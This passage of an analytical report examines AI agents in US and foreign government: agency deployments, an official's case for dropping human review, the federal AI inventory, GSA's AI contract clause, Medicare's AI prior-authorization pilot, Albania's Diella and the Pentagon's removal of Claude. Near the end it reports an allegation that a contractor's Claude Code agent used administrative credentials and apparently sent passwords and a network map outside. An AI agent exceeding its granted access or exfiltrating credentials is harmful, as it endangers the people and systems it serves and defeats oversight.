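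Gleason contrasted this with the agent she uses at home. After months of trying to recover tax that the District of Columbia had wrongly withheld, she gave the problem to the agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill to prove her address, requested the bill, uploaded it, and followed up by phone. She hadn't yet confirmed that the refund would arrive. She also asked how people could limit an agent that uses their login, withdraw its access, and keep track of which tools they had authorised.

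Gleason's description of HHS seems to conflict with a product launch two weeks earlier. On 20 October Google introduced Gemini for Government Services, which uses agents for tasks with several steps, and named HHS as an early user. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) lists tasks such as comparing vendors' bids with purchasing rules, checking pay stubs submitted by the public, and blacking out private details in documents before release. The product is still in preview, so a small group at HHS may be testing agents that most of its staff can't use. HHS also plans to award a contract for Claude models without competition, according to a Nextgov report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The contract would widen access to a model, which is a different problem from the lack of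 connections Gleason complained about.

Google says its product follows the access rules already in an agency's systems and logs what the agents do. How much this protects the public depends on whose access rights an agent takes on. Of the tasks Google lists, redaction most needs a person's approval beforehand, because nobody can recall a released document that still shows a patient's name.

Some agencies already run agents from business-software companies. *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), an ExecutiveGov article that also advertises a conference on the subject, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses agents at its virtual contact centre to help collect patient information. In July the VA awarded Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, under which agents will route triage cases and verify benefits. Salesforce also supplies agents to three offices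 of the IRS, and one of its executives said the agents won't pay out money or make final decisions.

That promise covers the most obvious risk but not many smaller actions. For example, an agent that puts a veteran in the wrong queue has made no final decision about his care, but he may wait longer to see a doctor.

### "Untenable" after the cuts

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), said at a conference on 21 October 2026 that the government no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop and should let AI tools do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was rejecting the usual assurance that a person checks the work of government AI. His approach would replace prior approval with review after the work is done.

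Rojas wants agents to have minimal privileges, and he would let them run without a person only where an agency has a good risk framework, has analysed its networks, keeps a buffer zone between those networks and the outside, and monitors them continuously. These security conditions suit an agent that watches network traffic better than one that handles farm loans, because network monitoring can reveal that an agent contacted a server it shouldn't have, but not that it misread a farmer's income. His remarks describe what he thinks USDA should do and don't show that it already runs agents this way.

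His argument about staff shortages is partly right. An agency that has lost half its reviewers can't review as much, and asking the remaining staff to approve everything would probably produce the careless clicking that NIST warned of. But an agency with too few people to check an agent's work may also have too few to write the risk framework and monitor the agent's logs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in March that workforce cuts had left the IRS with fewer employees able to develop and support AI tools. The cuts also make an agent harder to remove, because fewer people remain who could take over its work.

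Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas at the same conference. He argued for keeping humans in the loop, saying that whoever gives a child a gun is responsible for the consequences.

### What the federal inventory counts

A public list of the government's AI uses should show which of these systems can take actions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, requires them to report their AI uses every year. The latest consolidated list covers 2025 and appeared in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, up from roughly 2,100 the year before, and leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

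Part of the increase comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research projects and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total grew by about half instead of 69%. Many entries are also not yet in ordinary use. Of those for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

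Agencies labelled 445 entries, or 12%, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects on people. The VA reported 215 of them, followed by the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Energy Department. Government Executive (2026) names three of the VA's: a tool that summarises clinical data, a voice bot for its call centre, and a system that detects unusual behaviour on its network "w/ Automated Enforcement". Going by the names, the first only writes text and the last acts by itself, so the high-impact label is a poor guide to whether a system is an agent.

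Agencies decided that another 110 entries, which had at first looked high-impact, were not. Many said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argues that it is much easier to tell whether a system forms part of a decision than whether it is the main part. An agent that gathers the evidence, drafts the refusal and gives both to a hurried official might fall outside the definition, even though its draft would often determine the outcome.

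Nobody seems to have published a count of the entries that are agents. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification", which might make a count possible. But the form has no questions about whether a system can change records, whose login it uses, or who approves its actions. For high-impact systems in full use, it does have questions about a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Brookings found that over 85% of the entries for those systems lacked some of the required risk information.

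OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses once for the whole agency, unless a use is high-impact. The list includes generating code, running security controls, managing help-desk tickets, posting on social media and booking travel, all jobs in which an agent could hold write access. An agency could therefore report a coding agent like Kiro, the agent behind Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, only under the line "generating code using AI", even if it held a production credential.

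The inventory also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, and a few months later Noyes said that it had approved 139. The FBI had not completed the risk requirements for any of the nine high-impact uses it had listed as deployed, and the Justice Department missed the April deadline for compliance.

### The contract clause of October 2026

GSA has more influence over providers than over what agencies connect to their AI systems, and it has used that influence to write a standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft, dated 6 March, would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used to perform a contract, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). GSA revised the draft in June and received over 75 comments during the summer. It issued the clause at the end of September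 as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and that contracting officers may add to existing ones. The clause covers AI the government buys, including document and office tools with AI features. A contractor's internal use of AI normally falls outside it, so a company that writes federal software with a coding agent may never have to mention the agent.

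Under the clause, companies that host, secure or maintain a system may use government data only as far as the contract requires, and any subcontractor that handles the data must accept the same obligations. Nvidia had asked for this approach in its comments, arguing that obligations should apply to whoever handles the data rather than to whoever built the model.

GSA also protects what it calls "government usage context", meaning information that exists because the government used the AI and that shows how the government works. For example, if an office asked a model 400 questions in a week about one drug company's filings, the pattern would suggest an investigation even if no question mentioned one. An agent's log would reveal more, because it would list which databases the agent opened and in what order.

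Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safety limits or degrades its performance. That deadline is short for a chat tool but long for an agent, since one that processes 500 documents a day could mishandle 3,500 after a faulty update before the provider has to notify the agency. An update that only makes a model use its tools more freely might not require notice unless the provider regards it as weakening a safety limit.

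The government may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the provider fixed a performance problem. Suspension is the closest provision to revocation in the clause, but it applies to the model and not to the access an agency has given it. After a suspension, the accounts and keys that the agency created for an agent still work until an administrator cancels them.

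If the government ends a contract because of the provider's failings, the provider owes at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of taking the system out of service. If removing a system bought on a $2 million order costs $700,000, the provider owes $500,000 and the agency pays the other $200,000, plus the cost of any replacement.

### How buyers and industry reacted

Much of the argument over the drafts concerned politics. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the earlier drafts included these principles. The final clause mostly drops the term. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She thinks the change reflects how unworkable the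 requirement was, both technically and as a contract term.

Contractors must still hand over documents tied to the principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose views they dislike.

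Industry responded less favorably. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which speaks for technology companies, sees many improvements but says parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause gives officials less room to pressure a vendor politically, though still some. Most of that room probably comes from the right to suspend. An agency needs to be able to suspend a failing model without first proving a breach of contract, but because the clause as issued no longer ties suspension to performance, an official could also use it to punish a company.

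## AI in public decisions: Medicare approvals and Albanian procurement

An official who signs every refusal that an AI system drafts holds the formal authority, but the system largely determines who gets refused. A government can also give an AI system a title but few decisions to make. In six American states, contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled, use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician must review every refusal on medical grounds. In Albania, the prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025, but there seems to be no record of it deciding a tender.

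### What the Medicare pilot covers

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, had rarely required them to get approval before treating a patient, which was part of its appeal. In HPPR's public-radio report *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), a 70-year-old Oklahoman says she paid more for traditional Medicare because she didn't want private insurers denying her claims.

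The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brought prior approval to part of traditional Medicare in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, chose six states and assigned one company to each. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the companies are Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

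CMS's notice, *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), lists the treatments in the pilot, including steroid injections in the spine for pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, treatments for incontinence and impotence, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

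CMS has good reason to check some of these claims. Financial Express cites figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, showing that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on the listed services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes. The average cost of a skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. But WISeR reviews skin substitutes only where Medicare already has a local policy on them. CMS deliberately included one region without such a policy so that the results would apply more widely, and in that region the pilot does not review the most expensive item on its list.

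### From the request to the answer

A doctor in Oklahoma who wants to give a spinal injection sends a request with the patient's records to Humata, either directly or through the regional claims processor, a private insurer that handles Medicare's bills. Humata first checks that the patient, the doctor and the treatment fall within the pilot. If the patient's Medicare number is missing or wrong, Humata dismisses the request without considering the medical question, and the doctor has to submit a new one.

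Otherwise, the company's software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's published coverage rules. Under the May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide*, the answer should normally arrive within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

Software may approve a request alone, but CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and, when resubmitting, can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the medical condition.

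A doctor can also treat the patient without approval. If the company has already refused approval, the claims processor will deny her bill, and she or the patient can then appeal. If she never asked for approval, the processor holds the bill and sends it to the same company, which requests the records and gives her 45 days to supply them. CMS describes prior approval as voluntary, but a doctor who skips it treats the patient before the company decides whether Medicare should pay.

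Formally, only the claims processor denies claims, but the notice requires it to follow the company's decision. The processor also creates the tracking number that links each decision to a later bill. The companies send their decisions through a Medicare document system, where they register as review contractors. They don't seem to have direct write access to payment records, so an error in a company's software could produce thousands of wrong decisions but couldn't change the bills.

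CMS could end the pilot more easily than Klarna could stop using its support assistant. Doctors would go back to billing as they did in 2025, and the claims processors are still in place. Ending the pilot may become harder by 2031 if CMS adds services and the processors lose the staff who used to review such claims.

### How the companies earn money

CMS pays the companies for refusals but not for approvals. For each refusal that counts, CMS takes the average amount Medicare pays in that area for a visit that includes the treatment, and subtracts a share for claims Medicare would have refused anyway. The company gets 25% of the rest, and CMS cuts that payment by up to a tenth if the company scores badly on quality.

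If the average is $1,000 and Medicare previously refused 3% of such claims, the company gets a quarter of $970, or $242.50. With the worst possible quality score, it still gets about $218.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against needless refusals. A company earns only one payment per patient and treatment, however many times it refuses, and it bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission. It earns nothing if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days, and CMS takes the money back after a successful appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

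Most of these protections depend on the doctor persisting. If she gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit catches the mistake and CMS acts on it. Appealing is also difficult because Medicare's appeals process covers denied bills, not refused requests. A patient who never has the injection has no bill to appeal, so the doctor must first treat him and risk not being paid.

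The companies have their own reason to avoid careless refusals, since they must do another review each time a doctor resubmits. This probably matters much more for a $300 injection, where the fee may barely cover the work, than for a $20,000 skin substitute.

### The first ten months

CMS announced the six companies on 6 November 2025, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies began accepting requests 60 days later, on 5 January 2026, for treatments from 15 January, according to the accounting firm Blue & Co.

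CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes Humata's chief executive acknowledging an "aggressive rollout". It also describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for a single injection because he learned only at the clinic that he needed approval. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the Medicare pilot, cites a Washington Post investigation that found delays in all six states. Ohio's online portal didn't work for months, and an executive at a urology practice there said the typical wait was two weeks.

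CMS's own letters support many of these complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for records about the pilot and received about 1,800 pages. The records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct their performance, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit such a plan for missing its deadlines in Washington state.

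The best evidence on service use comes from a research letter in JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, spinal injections fell 15.0% and the other listed services fell 19.5% relative to the earlier level. TechTarget adds that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes a general fall in care an unlikely explanation.

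Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't show what the AI contributed. A doctor may stop offering an injection because the forms take too long, whether a person or an AI reads them. In its request for applications, CMS cites an earlier fall in spending that didn't involve the WISeR companies. Medicare began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments, and its half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

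Some members of Congress want to stop the pilot. On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on it, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Other members introduced resolutions to repeal it, and more than 60 asked CMS to wind it down by the end of 2026. The amendment has no force unless Congress passes it as part of a law, and the pilot was still running in the autumn.

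### Diella's title and Diella's work

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, said in September 2025 that the AI system Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The Greek news site reporter.gr (*Ράμα*) noted at the time that the government had given no details about human oversight or the risk of someone manipulating the system.

The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could sit in parliament, which a computer program can't, so Diella is a minister in name only. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. A company that lost a tender because of Diella would presumably still bring its complaint against the public body that ran the tender.

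Albania soon scaled back Rama's promise. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the country will not hand procurement over to Diella exclusively. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj then described the use of AI in procurement as a goal for "autumn of next year", according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a report from the government's Media and Information Agency. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement under which a United Nations agency will advise Albania's central purchasing body for six months. The report is undated, so the goal could have been autumn 2026 or autumn 2027.

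In late 2026, Diella's visible role in procurement was still that of presenter. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella introduced a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message. The outlet's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", which will soon join Diella in the new system. Neither the government's statements nor the press coverage identifies a tender that Diella scored or awarded, or a procurement database that it can change.

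Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for the embezzlement of public money. 24 ore's *OCCRP* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella over alleged tender-rigging and cooperation with a criminal group. The investigation is not a finding of guilt, but it weakens Rama's argument that an AI system is incorruptible because it has no personal interests, since the people who build and instruct the system do have interests.

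A program that scores every bid strictly by the rules can still produce a corrupt result. If a ministry writes an ambulance tender that only one dealer's model can satisfy, the program will choose that dealer. A good program might flag the suspicious wording, but someone would still have to act on the warning. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption specialist at King's College London, thinks the idea is worth exploring if it helps Albania meet the European Union's demands on corruption. That seems a reasonable argument for testing AI in procurement, but it doesn't depend on making the AI a minister.

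Removing Diella from procurement would cost Albania little at present, beyond some embarrassment, because no purchasing office seems to depend on it.

### Assistants that issue documents

Diella has a longer record from before its appointment, when it was a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's services website. It helped people and businesses obtain official documents with electronic stamps.

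Ukraine's digital ministry launched a similar but better-defined service, Diia.AI, as a public test in September 2025. Citizens logged in to Diia, the state's online portal, could ask the assistant for an income certificate and receive it in their accounts. Diia.AI was therefore an agent and not just a chat tool. The certificate was the only service it could provide this way at launch, and the ministry described others as planned.

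An income certificate is a good first task for an AI assistant because it involves almost no judgement. The state already holds the figures, the citizen asks for her own record, and she can read the result before she gives it to a bank. The worst likely error is that the assistant shows her someone else's income. Deciding whether she qualifies for a benefit is different because an official has to weigh facts, and the assistant's recommendation might settle the matter before the official begins.

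### When advice becomes the decision

Cohere says its technology automates approvals and never denies care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Even if that is true, the software may still influence denials. When it approves the clear cases, a clinician who receives one of the others knows that the software found something missing, and has to decide that it was wrong before approving the request. A clinician with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Researchers call the resulting tendency to defer to the software "automation bias", and critics of WISeR cite it as a reason to doubt that clinical review protects patients.

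The obvious measure is the override rate, or how often clinicians depart from what the software suggests, but a low rate is ambiguous. If a company's software approves 600 of 1,000 requests and clinicians approve only 10 of the other 400, the software may have been right about nearly all of the 390 they refused, or the clinicians may have hardly looked.

To find out, the company could send a random 100 of the 400 to other clinicians, mixed with requests the software had approved, without revealing which were which. If these clinicians approved 15 of the 100, about 60 of the 400 probably deserved approval, and roughly 50 patients would have missed out on it because reviewers deferred to the software. If they approved two or three, the low override rate would mean the software works well. The company could also add a few files with deliberate errors, count how many its reviewers catch, and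 record how long each review takes.

In its request for applications, CMS says it plans to collect data that include approvals and refusals, decision times, resubmissions, refusals that a company later reverses, and the results of appeals. These data show how often a company changes its answer after a doctor objects, but not how often a clinician disagrees with the software before the company sends its first decision. The list isn't exhaustive, so CMS may collect this too, but each company would need to save the software's suggestion before a clinician opens the file.

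Reversals are also hard to interpret. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests got approval on the first try. When a resubmitted request succeeds, the first refusal was probably wrong if the doctor sent the same records, but it may have been correct if she added a missing scan. An audit of randomly chosen refusals would be better evidence because it would include patients whose doctors gave up.

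Albania could build in a check on Diella's influence before the system scores its first bid. Officials could rank a sample of bids themselves before they see Diella's ranking, and the purchasing body could publish both rankings. If officials always chose Diella's winner when they saw its ranking first, but only three times in four when they ranked the bids themselves first, Diella would be influencing one award in four, even if officials signed every contract.

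## Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, removed Claude from its networks in 2026. The president and the defense secretary announced the ban on 27 February, and in early October news outlets reported that the department had confirmed it no longer used Anthropic's products. The removal took about seven months, even though Claude mostly wrote text for people to read. Klarna has not switched off its support assistant and can only estimate what that would take.

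### What Claude did on classified networks

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in the August ruling, and most of its background facts were undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

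Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Its best-known use there was in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that helps militaries analyse intelligence and choose targets. Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* relays a Washington Post report that Maven had included Claude since 2024. The Post's sources said that during the war with Iran, Maven produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance.

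CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source familiar with the work, who said Claude mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and pointing out patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still in the loop. Giving each target 15 minutes of human attention would take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Montgomery didn't say how many people checked the targets or how much of the work went through Claude.

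In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes this access as closer to a chatbot's than to an agent's. Claude was layered on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that carry out actions such as firing a weapon. This fits the Post's account, in which Maven could display coordinates but a person still had to order the strike. Claude's standing access in Maven was therefore mainly permission to read. As with the Medicare reviews, a system that only advises can still influence many decisions.

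Pentagon developers widely used the coding agent Claude Code, and some had built their own agents to search large amounts of data. A coding agent needs write access to at least the files it edits, but the Reuters report doesn't say whether any of these agents could change production systems.

Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the tool couldn't block anything. The limits in Anthropic's usage policy were only contract terms, so the Pentagon and its contractors had to end Claude's access themselves.

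### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

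Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes its statement, which accused the company of inserting itself into the chain of command. Amodei answered that the restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

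The dispute was largely about who sets the rules. If the law already forbade both uses, the military would have given up little in practice by accepting the restrictions. But it would have conceded that a supplier can write such terms, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic was asking for a promise that it had no technical means of enforcing.

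Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, has since described the restrictions as much broader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin's ruling, however, the Pentagon's version of the policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence by January, and Anthropic then agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions.

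On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

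Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. After a public backlash, it amended the agreement to add protections against domestic surveillance, so Claude's replacement also came with restrictions.

### The 180-day order

The federal definition of a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage, subvert or spy on a system through one of its suppliers. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the first week of March. It had previously taken such action against foreign companies such as Huawei, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label.

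On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work that directly supported national-security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan to limit the risk.

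The rule required the units that depended most on Claude to show that no alternative existed. This became harder as more models from OpenAI, Google and xAI became available. Officials don't seem to have said how many units applied or succeeded.

Hegseth had first barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Amodei said the formal notice covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

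The military kept using Claude in Iran after the ban, and commanders told the Washington Post that they would continue until they had a viable replacement. Trump's order allowed this by giving the military six months to stop using it. Critics can fairly ask why anyone would run a war with software they expected the supplier to sabotage. A defender could answer that removing a tool during the fighting would have been riskier than phasing it out, but that doesn't explain why, as Lin noted, the Pentagon kept negotiating a new contract with Anthropic after the ban and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

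### Why swapping the model was the easy part

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Palantir had reason to say so, since it wanted to keep its place in military software. But the claim is probably right about the swap itself, because a developer can often change models by changing the address to which a program sends its requests.

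Much of the software depends on how the model formats its answers. Suppose a workflow asks Claude to list the ships named in 200 reports, one per line, and a second program copies each line onto a map. If the new model starts its answer with a polite sentence, the second program may treat that sentence as a ship's name. If the new model omits uncertain names that Claude marked with a question mark, the program will still run, but the map will be missing ships. Someone has to test every such workflow and rewrite its instructions. According to the Reuters report, people used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

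The replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security sells software protection to the government, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

A hypothetical unit might have 40 workflows that each take three days to rewrite and test. One developer would need 120 working days, almost six months, and four would need six weeks. If a three-month security review starts only when the four finish, the unit waits more than four months, however good the new model is. Hiring more developers shortens the rewriting and testing but not the review.

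Staff also had to learn what mistakes the new model makes, which a count of migrated systems wouldn't show. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. She thinks the risk is highest early in the transition.

Some people didn't want to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that career technical staff hated the order because they had only just persuaded military users to trust AI. A Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the removal because they were still building workflows with Claude. One agency's chief information officer also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The sources spoke anonymously, and people who objected had the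 most reason to talk to a reporter. Still, delaying made sense for those who expected a settlement, since anyone who rebuilt everything in March might have had to change it back in June.

### Forecasts and the record

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September, eight days after the 180 days ran out, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If he was counting systems, the last 10% could have included the hardest ones to move.

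A department spokesperson then told the trade publication MeriTalk that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The South Korean news site iNews24 summarised a BBC report of 5 October that said the same. By that account, the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. The delay looks shorter, since 5 October is only five weeks after 31 August.

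Maven's move off Claude is the hardest event in this record to put a date on. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. He was in charge of the change and had good reason to present it as a success. The iNews24 summary lists Maven among the places where the military had used Claude, but it doesn't say when that use ended. Michael's claim is plausible because Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, had an unusually strong incentive to rebuild quickly.

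The department as a whole took about seven months to remove Claude, less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. His estimate was for replacing one system with another, whereas Maven kept its system and changed the model inside it. Lockheed Martin had forecast "minimal impacts" on its own work because it didn't depend on any single model provider. The military, by contrast, had relied on a single model, as Michael admits.

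The word "ceased" also covers both teams that had a tested replacement for Claude and teams that went back to Excel. In the spring, one official told Reuters that staff were searching some large datasets by hand in Excel, a job they had previously given to Claude. Neither Michael nor the spokesperson said how many teams were in each group.

The word may not cover every use, either. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and excluded supply-chain work and the things that Anthropic refuses to do. He may have been speaking loosely in a live interview. But Lin found in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing security flaws, which Michael had described in May as a separate matter.

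### GenAI.mil and a contractor's agent

The models that replaced Claude have different levels of access. The Pentagon runs some in classified systems such as Maven and others on GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff could not build agents on it, connect other software to it or use it inside their email. The same official pays for Claude at home and claimed to do four hours of government work with it in 20 minutes. This is one person's estimate, and it reflects a model's access at least as much as its quality.

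However, a Navy photograph published with the article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents on 23 July. Both accounts can be true if "agent" meant different things. Many chat products use the word for a saved set of instructions and documents, which a sailor could create without connecting anything to email or other software. The official evidently meant a system that could act in other programs, since the complaint was about the missing connections. Alternatively, the department may have opened the feature to some units first. The caption doesn't describe what the sailors' agents could reach, but the first explanation seems more likely. In that case GenAI.mil was still a chat tool for most of its users in September.

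An agent with far more access may have reached a Pentagon system without official approval. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation published on 29 October. According to WIRED, an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude Code account to a production environment on the Pentagon's unclassified network, which several intelligence agencies used. The contractor's credentials gave the agent administrative access, so it could deploy software and create cloud servers. It reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

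Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. It didn't name the investigators or say whether it denied that the connection existed. If WIRED is right, the agent had, through a person's own credentials, the kind of standing write access that led to the deletion at PocketOS, and people carrying out an order to remove Anthropic's products from official systems would not have found it. The summary doesn't date the two months, so the agent may have run before the ban, during the phase-out or both.

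### Two laws, two courts

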